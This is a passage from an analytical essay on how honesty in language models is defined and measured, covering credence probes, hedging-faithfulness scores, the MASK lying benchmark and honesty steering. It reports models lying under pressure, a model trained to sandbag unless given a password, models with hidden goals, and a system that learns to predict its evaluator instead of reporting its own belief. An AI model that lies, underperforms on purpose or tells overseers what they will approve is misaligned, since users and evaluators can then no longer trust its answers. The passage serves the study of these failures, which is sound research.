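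The distinction behind this view is at least as old as the theologian Augustine's *On Lying*, which held that a person can say something false without lying if he thinks it is true, and can lie while saying something true if he thinks it is false and passes it off as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the most widely accepted modern definition: a liar tells another person something she believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. Its example of a true lie comes from Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which Fascist guards ask the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins and tries to mislead the guards by sending them to the cemetery, where they find him. Some philosophers also require a lie to be false, but they keep the requirement that the speaker believes it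 is false.

According to a review of *Truth and Truthfulness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished two virtues of truthfulness, accuracy (care in forming beliefs) and sincerity (expressing the beliefs one has). The reviewer imagines someone who shouts a warning about a bear whenever an enemy approaches in a convincing bear suit. The warning is sincere and as careful as anyone could expect, but false.

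Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, apply the same separation to language models. A model is accurate if its belief matches the facts, and it lies if it makes a statement that differs from its belief in order to convince the listener. They put the model under pressure to make a false statement, then find its belief by asking neutral questions several times and checking that the answers agree. Across 27 models available by early 2025, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). A benchmark that measured only correctness would have made the models trained with more computation look more honest.

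Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, put the difference into formulas. Suppose a question asks for the value of some variable Y and an agent answers y. The answer is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if, for every other possible value ŷ,

Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | observations)

where Pr_A is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world. An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess, which it can always give, whereas a truthful answer may require knowledge that it lacks. Friedl and colleagues prove that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, because its best guesses are then always correct. So the truth view and the credence view disagree only about models that make mistakes.

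*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, a 2025 survey, defines honesty as the capacity to state both what a model believes and what is factually accurate. A model with a false belief can't do both, because stating that belief would be inaccurate.

### What would count as a representation of credence

To find out whether a person thinks P is more likely than Q, one can offer her a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. This doesn't work on a language model, which can't collect the dollar and might not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that researchers have a different advantage with models, since they can see and change every activation. The paper proposes four conditions that make it useful to call something in those activations a belief.

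| Condition | For beliefs | For credences |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readout is mostly right about claims that the model should know | It scores well under a rule such as the Brier score |
| Coherence | Beliefs are consistent, extend to logical combinations of sentences, and don't change with rephrasing | Credences obey the laws of probability |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works across subjects | A score of 0.8 means the same credence in geography as in chemistry |
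| Use | The model uses the representation, as one uses a belief, to determine its output | Larger changes in the score have suitably larger effects on the output |

Herrmann and Levinstein extend their accuracy and coherence conditions to credences, and apply the same idea to uniformity and use. A representation can meet each of the four conditions to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

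Herrmann and Levinstein require a readout of a model's beliefs to be accurate on claims that researchers can check and that the model ought to know from its training. They argue that nobody can work out what a speaker believes without assuming that she is right about obvious things. Someone learning an unknown language, for example, starts with remarks about whether it is raining. The condition still allows for false beliefs, as the credence view is supposed to, because a readout can pass on the locations of cities and still give a high score to a false claim about chemistry. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, because a developer could give a model misleading evidence that made badly wrong beliefs reasonable. They chose accuracy because reasonableness is harder to test and because true beliefs do more to explain why a model performs well.

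Coherence is easier to test because it doesn't need an answer key. The credences in a claim and its negation should sum to 1:

c(A) + c(not A) = 1

If a readout gives 0.8 to "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and 0.5 to "Canberra is not the capital of Australia", the two scores add up to 1.3 instead of 1, so either the readout is poor or the model's credences are incoherent. If the model gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.8 to "Proust was a French author", its credence that both are true must be between 0.7 and 0.8 to be coherent. Swapping the order of the two claims shouldn't change that credence, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same score as "the dog is to the left of the cup".

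A readout that gives 0.5 to every sentence passes the negation test perfectly, so passing that test proves little by itself. That readout fails on "A or not A", which should get 1. Other properties, such as what most Westerners believe, are more troublesome because they are coherent in many more cases. Herrmann and Levinstein found in earlier work that a method Burns and colleagues published in 2022, which looks for belief mainly through coherence, was fragile. Probes that Azaria and Mitchell had selected for accuracy alone did no better. On common facts, their accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the data included negations.

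Uniformity rules out a readout that works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities. It also rules out a truth probe that scores chemistry claims lower than geography claims when the model has the same credence in both. Herrmann and Levinstein regard the different directions that Marks and Tegmark found for affirmative and negated statements as weak evidence that current models fall short on uniformity. But they treat the condition as a practical one, so a method that reads different layers for different sentences would still count as uniform if researchers could predict in which layer the model evaluates each kind of sentence.

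Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the use criterion with a hypothetical example. A model advises someone who is going out in the rain to take an umbrella. Researchers then push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model recommends a newspaper instead. If the model has credences, the size of the push matters too. Lowering its credence in rain from 0.9 to 0.8 should rarely change its advice about the umbrella, but lowering it to 0.05 should. Use is hard to test because nobody knows all the ways in which a model might use a belief. True beliefs are as useful to a model that tries to deceive people as to one that tries to inform them, so researchers can't expect one particular change in the output.

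### What a credence direction would and would not show

A direction that met these conditions would often give scores that look wrong to someone expecting a truth detector. In the table, a perfect truth readout scores true claims 1 and false claims 0.

| Case | Credence readout | Truth readout |
|---|---|---|
| The model is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia | High for Sydney | 0 for Sydney |
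| "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" | About 0.5 | 0 or 1, though nobody knows which |
| New measurements suggest that yesterday was sunny, but it was overcast | Rises for "sunny" | Stays at 0 |
| The same claim appears in other words, or with "perhaps" in front | No change | No change |

The third case adapts an example from Friedl and colleagues, in which a system receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about sunshine, which nobody measured. Its credence that the day was sunny should change with the reports by the amount Bayes' rule gives. If it starts at 0.3 and the new measurements are four times as likely on a sunny day as on other days, the odds go from 3:7 to 12:7 and the credence rises to about 0.63. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a representation must follow this rule to count as a belief, but it would be hard to regard a readout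 as a belief if it never responded to evidence in the prompt.

New text in a prompt doesn't always provide new evidence. In another of Friedl and colleagues' examples, the wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". A capable system that learns of this should ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from its other information. An instruction to argue for a claim also provides no evidence for it. Ren and colleagues kept phrases such as "new evidence suggests" out of the prompts that pressure models to lie, because such phrases might change what the model believes. Under this kind of pressure, a credence readout should stay the same when the model's statement changes.

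A high score on such a readout doesn't show that the claim is true or that the model is calibrated. If a model has a credence of 0.9 in each of a thousand claims and only 600 are true, a faithful readout still gives 0.9 for all of them.

The score also does not show that the model is being honest. A model with a credence of 0.05 in a claim might sincerely deny the claim or assert it as a lie. To tell these cases apart, one has to compare the score with what the model says. If researchers use steering to raise the model's credence in a false claim it is asserting, the mismatch disappears, but only because the model now mistakenly believes the claim instead of lying about it.

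The comparison needs a rule for which credences make a plain assertion insincere. In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili considers the possible rules using the example of a politician, George, who says that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction.

| Rule: the assertion is insincere if George ... | Credence 0 | Credence 0.25 | Credence 0.4 | Credence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| believes it to be certainly false | Yes | No | No | No |
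| believes it to be at least probably false | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| thinks it more likely false than true | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| does not believe it to be true | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Marsili takes "probably" to mean 0.75 in his example. He prefers the third rule because someone who has no idea whether his claim is true is bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, and not quite lying. Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, objects to drawing the line at outright belief. A speaker who gives rain a probability of 0.6 but says it won't rain exposes her listener to the same kind of risk as a liar, though less of it. Marsili holds that sincerity comes in degrees but lying doesn't, whereas Jung (2026), in *Gradual Lies*, argues that lying does too. A credence readout provides the number used in all these rules, but it doesn't settle which rule to apply.

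Even a good rule for comparing credence with assertion would miss some deception, because a true statement can mislead. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that he has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Mary is sure that her statement is true, so a readout of her credence would match it, yet John would wrongly conclude that she had not seen Valentino.

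### How accurate a perfect credence readout would be

Suppose a model judges 1,000 statements and is confidently right about 940 and confidently wrong about 60. A readout that perfectly tracks truth classifies all 1,000 correctly. One that perfectly tracks the model's credence has 94% accuracy when tested against the facts, so it looks like a good truth probe. The two readouts differ only on the 60 statements the model gets wrong.

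A researcher can't tell from overall accuracy which of the two they have found. A truth probe that is wrong at random 6% of the time also has 94% accuracy, but it gets about 56 of those 60 statements right, whereas the credence readout gets none right. If the researcher leaves those 60 out, the test can't distinguish the two hypotheses.

The choice also matters for detecting lies. In the same example, suppose the model says the opposite of what it believes about 20 of the 940 statements it is right about, and is sincere about everything else. A detector that flags every false verdict flags 80, of which 60 are honest mistakes. A detector that compares each verdict with the model's credence flags only the 20 lies. If the model also lied about one of the 60 statements it is wrong about, its verdict would be true, and the truth-based detector would miss the lie.

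Uncertainty lowers the accuracy of a credence readout even when the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose it has a credence of 0.9 in half the claims and 0.6 in the rest, so that 90% of the first half and 60% of the second are true. Someone who knows only the credences does best to call every claim true, and her expected accuracy is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75

Calling the less certain claims false would be right only 40% of the time in that half, and mixing the two answers would give an accuracy in between. So no readout of credence alone can have an expected accuracy above 75%. Even a readout that measured the model's credence without error would have an AUROC of 0.70.

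An accuracy of 75% is the best that a credence probe can do here, although it would look mediocre in a paper on truth probes. A probe that reached 85% on many such claims would have to be using something other than credence, such as the topic. On 200 claims, accuracy would vary by about 3 percentage points from sample to sample, so 78% would not be surprising.

### Why a score based on truth rewards reporting one's credence

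Although the Brier score compares reports only with the facts, someone who wants the best score should report exactly her credence. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a payment scheme in which a person who reports x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim turns out true and 1 − x² dollars if it turns out false. The amounts subtracted are her Brier penalties. If her credence is p, she expects a penalty of

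E(x) = p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

Multiplying this out gives x² − 2px + p, which is the same as

E(x) = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on her report. The first is zero if x = p and positive otherwise, so she minimizes her expected penalty only by reporting her credence. With a credence of 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.21 if she reports 0.7, 0.25 if she reports 0.5, and 0.30 if she reports 1.

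Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper. Some simple rules lack it. If the penalty were the distance between the report and the truth value, then with a credence of 0.7 she would expect a penalty of 0.7 − 0.4x for reporting x. This is lowest at x = 1, so she would do best to report that she was certain.

The derivation also gives a measure of how much accuracy a speaker expects a listener to lose, which Krauss calls "expected epistemic damage". She calculates it from the speaker's own credence, because a rational person expects her own credences to be more accurate than any alternative. Suppose Ibbieta thinks the probability that Gris is in the cemetery is 0.1, and his answer moves the guards' credence from 0.2 to 0.8. Measured by the Brier score, he expects their penalty to rise from 0.10 to 0.58. Gris is in fact in the cemetery, so their actual penalty falls from 0.64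 to 0.04. Ibbieta is still insincere, because he expected his answer to make the guards less accurate.

The probe with the best Brier score is not necessarily the best measure of a model's credence. The p in the derivation is the credence of whoever chooses the report, whereas training on truth labels fits a probe to the facts. For the chemistry claims that the model believes at 0.95 but that are true only 60% of the time, a faithful credence readout has an expected Brier score of (0.95 − 0.6)² + 0.24, or about 0.36. A probe that outputs 0.6 has a better (lower) score of 0.24, even though it is less faithful to the model's credence. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition therefore makes sense only on claims that the model can be expected to know.

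Rewarding the model itself for true answers doesn't guarantee honesty either. Friedl and colleagues consider a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's verdicts. The system might learn to report its own best guess or to predict the engineer's verdict. If the engineer is always right during training, both policies earn full reward. They give different answers only later, on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator can make mistakes in some situation outside training, no training method that treats equally capable agents alike can rule out the second policy. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn to predict them, the most capable agents are certain to adopt that policy.

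### When the model is wrong

If a model wrongly believes that two drugs are safe together, an accurate readout of that belief doesn't help someone who asks about them. Defenders of the truth view can say that the readout is then least useful when the stakes are highest, and they are right to object to using it as a fact-checker. Augustine conceded that a sincere speaker may be at fault if he believes what he ought not to believe or thinks he knows what he doesn't. But the person asking about the drugs needs a model that is both honest and well informed, and measuring honesty by the facts would hide which of the two is missing.

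Dishonesty and incompetence also have different remedies. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates dishonesty, where a system states what it "believes" to be false, from incompetence, where it states a falsehood that it assesses to be true. Better training data or access to references may correct a false belief about drugs, but they won't help when a model has the right belief and says something else, for instance because its training rewarded it for pleasing the user. The document adds that where researchers can't tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true, they have no workable definition of honesty. The credence view depends on models having credences, which some philosophers doubt.

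A readout of false beliefs is also useful. For the chemistry claims, it would show developers that the model is overconfident, which a probe that outputs 0.6 would hide. Herrmann and Levinstein see this as a way to find areas where a model is systematically mistaken even though it seems to perform well overall. Finding these areas requires independently checking the facts for at least some of the claims.

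For other claims there is no such check. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that sends its operator a camera picture and laser scanner readings. The operator can't interpret the scanner readings, so the drone may estimate an object's distance far more accurately than the operator can. In such cases the system's best guess may be the best information available, even though it is sometimes wrong. A credence readout would give the operator that guess without relying on the drone to report it. However, researchers would have to develop the readout on claims they can check. A probe trained on people's labels could also learn to predict what people would say, just as the code-judging system could.

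## The view that honesty lies in the match between credence and wording

On the matching view, honesty is a relation between a speaker's credence and the confidence her wording expresses, so neither is honest or dishonest by itself. A forecaster who thinks rain has a probability of 0.6 is honest if she says "rain is slightly more likely than not", but not if she says "it will definitely rain", even though her credence is the same in both cases. A colleague who is sure of rain could honestly use the second sentence.

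The credence view also compares what a model says with what it believes, but it needs a rule for how low a credence makes a plain assertion insincere. The matching view replaces that rule with a quantity. If a speaker makes a claim P with an utterance U in a context C, then

gap = Pr(P | U, C) − c(P)

The first term is the speaker's expressed confidence and the second is her credence. She overclaims when the gap is positive and underclaims when it is negative.

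| Credence | Confidence the wording conveys | Gap | What the speaker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | States a firm belief firmly |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | Presents a guess as a guess |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | +0.35 | Overclaims |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.35 | Underclaims |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | +0.90 | Lies outright |

The formula doesn't include the claim's truth value, so a speaker who has a credence of 0.6 in a claim but expresses 0.95 confidence overclaims even if the claim is true. An outright lie is a very large overclaim on the same scale as smaller ones. Krauss's speaker, who gives rain a probability of 0.6 but says it won't rain, has a credence of 0.4 in what she says. If she sounds 95% sure, the gap between her expressed confidence and her credence is 0.55.

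Underclaiming is less clearly dishonest. A doctor who is 95% sure that a lump is harmless but says only that it might be leaves her patient more worried than she is. She has held something back, but most people wouldn't call her a liar. This is a reason to keep the sign of the gap between credence and wording, which distinguishes underclaiming from overclaiming.

### What a readout of the gap would need

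Researchers have found directions for hedging and for stated confidence, but even a perfect readout of wording can't measure the gap between credence and wording. Suppose a model replies "It's definitely Canberra" twice, once with a credence of 0.95 and once with a credence of 0.6. If "definitely" expresses a confidence of 0.95, the gap is 0 the first time and 0.35 the second, but the readout gives both replies the same score. A readout of credence alone can't measure the gap either, because a model can word the same belief firmly on one occasion and timidly on another.

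Measuring the gap between a model's credence and its wording requires a readout of both, for the same claim and on the same scale. Suppose a probe ranks claims perfectly by credence but compresses the scale, so that it outputs 0.725 for a credence of 0.95 and 0.55 for a credence of 0.6. Suppose also that the model words both answers to match its credence. If a researcher subtracts the probe's outputs from an accurate readout of the wording, the first answer seems to overclaim by 0.225 and the second by only 0.05, so the model's surest answers would look the least honest.

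In principle a single direction could do the subtraction, because the difference between two probes' weighted sums is another weighted sum:

(θ_w · x + b_w) − (θ_c · x + b_c) = (θ_w − θ_c) · x + (b_w − b_c)

If the first sum gives the log-odds of the expressed confidence and the second gives the log-odds of the credence, their difference is zero exactly when confidence and credence match. If a model has a credence of 0.6 but expresses a confidence of 0.95, the difference is 2.94 − 0.41 = 2.53. This works only if the activation x encodes both log-odds linearly.

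Training a probe for the gap between credence and wording requires claims on which the two vary independently, and labels that distinguish overclaiming from underclaiming. If replies are labelled only as matched or mismatched, and half the mismatched ones overclaim by as much as the other half underclaim, the average gap is zero in both groups. The difference between the group means then contains no information about the gap. If all the mismatched replies overclaim and every reply in the data sounds firm, a probe can separate the groups using credence alone.

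Steering has a similar limitation. Softening every answer by the same amount narrows the gap between credence and wording where the wording was too confident, but makes the wording too cautious where it already matched. The amount of steering has to depend on the individual answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) sets it from an internal estimate of accuracy.

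### The faithfulness score

The score that most later work uses comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*. For a reply that makes n assertions A, they define

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|

Here the decisiveness dec(A) is the expressed confidence, and conf(A) stands in for credence. To compute conf(A), Yona and colleagues sampled 20 more answers to the same question and subtracted from 1 the share that contradicted A. A judge model, Gemini Ultra, extracted the assertions, rated their decisiveness and looked for contradictions.

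Suppose a model says that someone was born in 1961, but 8 of the 20 further answers give another year, so its confidence is 0.6. If it states the year without hedging, its decisiveness is 1 and its faithfulness is 0.6. If it adds a hedge that a reader takes to mean 60%, its faithfulness is 1.

A plain average of these scores would overrate any model that is usually consistent. A model that never hedges and has an average confidence of 0.9 would score 0.9, even though its wording doesn't vary with its confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and gave each bin equal weight. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5 on the resulting measure, called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG).

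They tested five GPT and Gemini models on two sets of factual questions: PopQA, which includes many obscure people and things, and Natural Questions, which consists of real user queries. With a plain prompt, scores were between 0.52 and 0.57 because the models never hedged, even when their samples disagreed. Asking the models to hedge when uncertain improved some of their scores. With the same prompt, Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on PopQA, the best result, but only 0.59 on Natural Questions. Even in the best cases, decisiveness and confidence correlated weakly, as the models hedged some answers that were consistent across samples and firmly stated others that varied.

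The formula uses the absolute value of the gap, so it doesn't distinguish overstatement from understatement. A credence of 0.6 worded as 0.95 and a credence of 0.95 worded as 0.6 both score 0.65. The score also leaves out questions that the model declines to answer, which rose from about 1% with the plain prompt to 10% with the request to hedge. Finally, it measures credence by how often sampled answers agree, so someone who is 60% sure but gives the same answer every time would get a lower score for honestly saying "probably".

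### Whether hedging everything would pass

An obvious objection to the matching view is that a model could satisfy it by hedging every sentence. It couldn't, because it would then underclaim about everything it was sure of. The cMFG score is more forgiving than the definition, however. Suppose a model always sounds d sure, whatever its credence. With confidence levels weighted evenly from 0 to 1, the average distance between wording and confidence is d²/2 + (1 − d)²/2, so

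cMFG = 1/2 + d(1 − d)

This score is 0.5 for a model that always sounds certain and 0.75 for one that attaches an even-odds hedge to every answer. The hedging model would have scored higher than every model Yona and colleagues tested, even though its wording gives no information about its credence.

Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording that ignores confidence, whether the wording is always decisive or random, and *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express Their Uncertainty* (2025) calls 0.5 the worst case for uncorrelated wording. This is correct for wording that is always decisive. For random wording, it is correct only if each reply sounds either completely sure or completely dismissive. Wording drawn evenly from the whole range between those extremes would score about 0.67.

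*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for current leading models and concludes that their wording is weakly aligned with their confidence. Scores in that range could also occur with no alignment at all. It would be useful to report the correlation between wording and confidence as well, since a model that hedges every answer equally can't produce one.

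### How well recent models match

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, do not clearly do better. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested seven models, including non-reasoning versions for comparison, on mathematical, scientific, legal and other reasoning questions. They rated how decisive each step sounded and estimated the model's confidence in it in three ways: from token probabilities, from hidden states combined with token probabilities, and from agreement among ten resampled continuations.

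Most scores for the reasoning models fell between 0.64 and 0.78. They aren't comparable with the earlier figures, because Gani and colleagues average only over the range of confidence that a model actually shows. Across whole chains of reasoning, the rank correlation between wording and confidence was 0.63 when they measured confidence from token probabilities, but only 0.10 when they measured it by resampling. The resampling scores still averaged about 0.66 for the two models with full results, so a model can get a respectable score with almost no tendency to sound surer when it is surer.

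The matching view can depart far from what users care about. On HLE, a set of very hard expert questions, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered only 6% correctly. Its steps sounded 68% sure on average, and the three estimates of its confidence averaged between 65% and 73%, so on average the model was about as sure as it sounded. On the matching view, its main fault is therefore overconfidence, which is a failure of calibration, although matching averages can hide mismatches in individual steps.

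Prompts don't solve the problem. *MetaFaith* (2025) proposed prompts that tell a model it can sense its own uncertainty, which made the wording of ordinary models more faithful. When Gani and colleagues tried them on reasoning models, accuracy improved but faithfulness scores barely changed.

### Readers who hear the same hedge differently

Expressed confidence depends on the listener. Suppose half of a speaker's listeners take "probably" to mean 0.6 and half take it to mean 0.8. If her credence is 0.7, the average gap between her credence and what they understand is zero, but every listener is off by 0.1. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) addresses this by representing the confidence in a phrase as a distribution instead of a single number. This describes the disagreement better, but the speaker still has to choose one phrase for all her listeners, and the most we can ask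 is that it be right on average for them.

The disagreement also limits what anyone can measure. Tao and colleagues tested the scoring prompt from Yona's study against their own human ratings. The typical error was about 17 points out of 100 with GPT-5 as the judge and about 20 with GPT-5 mini. A 10-point gap on a single answer is therefore well within the judge's error. Averages over many answers are more reliable, unless the judge errs in the same direction each time.

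A model might also use hedges in its own way. If it says "perhaps" whenever its confidence is about 0.8, people will misread it at first, but they could learn what it means. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such consistent usage in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They measured a model's confidence by agreement among samples and, for each hedge, averaged it over all the sentences containing that hedge. They then checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

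On new questions from the same dataset, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16. On other datasets it was between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Much of the apparent consistency in how the models ranked their hedges across datasets came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without a hedge, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it stayed at 0.78 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. So most of these models don't use hedges consistently enough for a reader to learn how much confidence each one expresses, and their choice of hedge adds little information beyond whether they express doubt at all.

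### Politeness and style

People also hedge for reasons other than doubt. A passenger holding her ticket says "I think you may be in my seat" to a stranger, and both know she is sure. The definition of the gap can account for this because it includes the context. A listener who knows the convention ends up about as confident as the passenger, so the gap is near zero. A judge model that scores the words literally would wrongly report underclaiming. Liu and Cohan note that the use of hedges varies with culture, language and situation, so one sentence can have different gaps for different audiences.

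Training can produce a similar effect in models. Gani and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version that other researchers had trained on long chains of reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, average decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while confidence estimated from hidden states rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. The faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.53. The retrained model had picked up a habit of hesitating and correcting itself. It would be odd to call the mismatch insincere, since "Wait, let me check that" may just be how such a model starts a check.

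A gap is therefore evidence of a mismatch, but it isn't enough to show that a model is being dishonest. One way to remove the effect of style is to measure how the gap changes when the model has a reason to mislead. Suppose a polite assistant with a credence of 0.6 sounds 40% sure in a neutral conversation and 90% sure when instructed to sell something. The gaps are −0.2 and +0.3. Politeness affects both, so the change of 0.5 is a better measure of the sales instructions' effect than the +0.3 alone.

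### MASK and yes-or-no belief

Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark compares a model's behaviour with and without pressure in this way, but treats belief as yes or no. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with one open value, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate that value. In separate conversations, the model answers a neutral question about the proposition three times, plus two related questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. A judge model converts every reply into a value, and a statement made under pressure counts as a lie if its value differs from the one the neutral answers agree on.

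Stronger beliefs are more likely to pass the check for agreement. If a model gives each answer to a yes-or-no question with probability equal to its credence, a model with a credence of 0.95 gives the same answer three times with probability 0.95³ + 0.05³, or 0.86. With a credence of 0.6, the probability is 0.28. Once a belief passes the check, its strength no longer matters. A model that is 60% sure and firmly asserts its answer counts as fully honest, so the benchmark can't detect an overclaim of 0.35. That limitation is reasonable if the aim is to catch outright lies, where the gap between credence and wording is close to 0.9.

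The treatment of evasive answers is more troublesome, because an evasion raises the main honesty score as much as an honest statement does. Ren and colleagues told the judge that non-committal phrases such as "some people say" give no clear value, while claims such as "all scientific evidence indicates" do. They record evasive replies and cases without a consistent belief separately, and don't count them as lies. The score is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the share of examples on which the model lies.

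In the table, a model has a credence of 0.95 that Australia's capital is Canberra and 0.05 that it is Sydney, and someone presses it to say Sydney.

| Reply | Confidence conveyed in Sydney | Gap for Sydney | Counts as a lie? | Counts as honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's Sydney." | 0.95 | +0.90 | Yes | No |
| "Some people say it's Sydney." | 0.50 | +0.45 | No | No |
| The model changes the subject | None | None | No | No |
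| "It's Canberra." | 0.05 | 0 | No | Yes |

More hedging alone can therefore raise the main score. Suppose a model lies in 40 of 100 examples, is honest in 30 and evades in 30, so its score is 60%. If training replaces half of the lies with hedges such as "some people say", the score rises to 80%, although the model tells the truth no more often. The hedge has to leave the question open, because a milder one such as "probably" might still count as a clear statement.

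In Ren's full results, Llama-3.2-1B has the best score, 86.9%, because it lied in the smallest share of examples, 13.1%. It was also explicitly honest in the smallest share, 13.9%, and in the remaining 73% it either evaded or had no consistent belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied twice as often, in 26.6% of examples, but was explicitly honest in 47.6%, more than any other model. The share of explicitly honest statements, P(honest), is harder to raise by hedging, because evasive replies don't count towards it.

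Ren and colleagues tried to make two Llama-2 models more honest and measured the effect with the main score. A system prompt that asked for honesty raised the score by 12.2 points in the 7B model and 8.8 in the 13B model. Training the models to shift their activations towards those they have when told to be honest raised it by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively. Some of these gains could come from the models evading questions instead of lying.

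### Whether steering changes the claim or the wording

Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, used MASK to test a way of steering many layers at once. They ran pairs of prompts that tell a model to act honestly or dishonestly, took the difference between the activations at the last token, and used the main axis of variation in these differences as that layer's honesty direction. While the model runs, they add the direction to layer ℓ with strength

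α_ℓ = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²)

so the push is strongest at layer μ and fades over a number of layers set by σ. They compared this with no steering and with a constant push at the best single layer.

| Model | No steering | Single layer | Many layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.1 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.0 | 29.3 | 31.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
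| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 28.2 | 28.2 | 34.7 |

Steering many layers beat no steering in all seven models and beat steering a single layer in six. The distribution of steering across layers also mattered. In Llama 3.1 8B, spreading the same total strength evenly over all layers gave a score of 24.3, while concentrating it in a band around the best layer gave 11.9, which was worse than no steering. Góral and colleagues chose their settings on a quarter of MASK and then reported results for the whole benchmark, which may slightly inflate the scores for both single-layer and multi-layer steering.

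The honesty figures appear to be P(honest), not 1 − P(lie). Góral and colleagues report 14.0 for Llama 3.2 1B without steering, and Ren and colleagues found the model explicitly honest in 13.9% of examples but free of lies in 86.9%. If the figures are P(honest), softer wording can't explain the gains, since a lie that becomes an evasion doesn't raise the score. Firmer wording could explain some of them, because a model that used to evade the question and now states its belief raises the score even though it never lied. Góral and colleagues give one figure per model, without separating lies from evasions or measuring how firm the replies sound. The 17-point gain in Llama 3.1 8B might therefore come from fewer lies, fewer evasions or both.

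*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's comparison of honesty methods, partly avoids this problem through the format of its questions. It studied Claude models in five situations where they say things they seem to know are false. Without intervention, the models were honest in 27% of cases on average. Training on examples of honest answers to prompts that encourage deception raised this to 52%, and adding a prompt that calls for complete honesty raised it to 65%.

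How much wording could have contributed depends on the situation:

- In one, the user hints at a harmful purpose and the model picks the wrong option in a multiple-choice question that it otherwise gets right. It can reply only with a letter, so any improvement is a changed claim.
- In another, a model trained to do badly at mathematics without a password has to give a final number. Hedging can't make a wrong number right.
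- In a third, a model trained to pursue a hidden goal gets credit only for revealing it, so vagueness doesn't help.
- In the last two, one based on MASK and one about a secret instruction, a judge model looks for factually incorrect statements. A vague or evasive reply may contain none and pass as honest.

By construction, the unmodified model was never honest on the multiple-choice questions. The best combination of training and prompting raised honesty on these questions to about 80% or higher, which is good evidence that these methods can change what a model claims. Honesty rates on MASK and the secret instruction were similarly high, but some of the improvement there could come from softer wording. Wang and colleagues did not measure hedging in any of the five.

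Steering did worse than training in this comparison. It made the models somewhat more honest, but when Wang and colleagues asked a steered model to pick out its own lies, the AUROC was 0.54, barely above chance. The unmodified models reached 0.82 and the best trained ones 0.88. This is compatible with the results of Góral and colleagues, who tuned the strength of their steering across many layers, because Wang and colleagues took their direction from a single pair of prompts and applied it at one middle layer. Single-layer steering also failed to help the three Qwen models.

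Both studies could separate a changed claim from softer wording with one more measurement. The judge would rate how sure each reply sounds, as in Yona's study, as well as recording which answer it gives. If a steered model still says "Sydney" but sounds 50% sure instead of 95%, its claim hasn't changed but its gap has shrunk from 0.90 to 0.45.

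## The view that there may be no single credence to track

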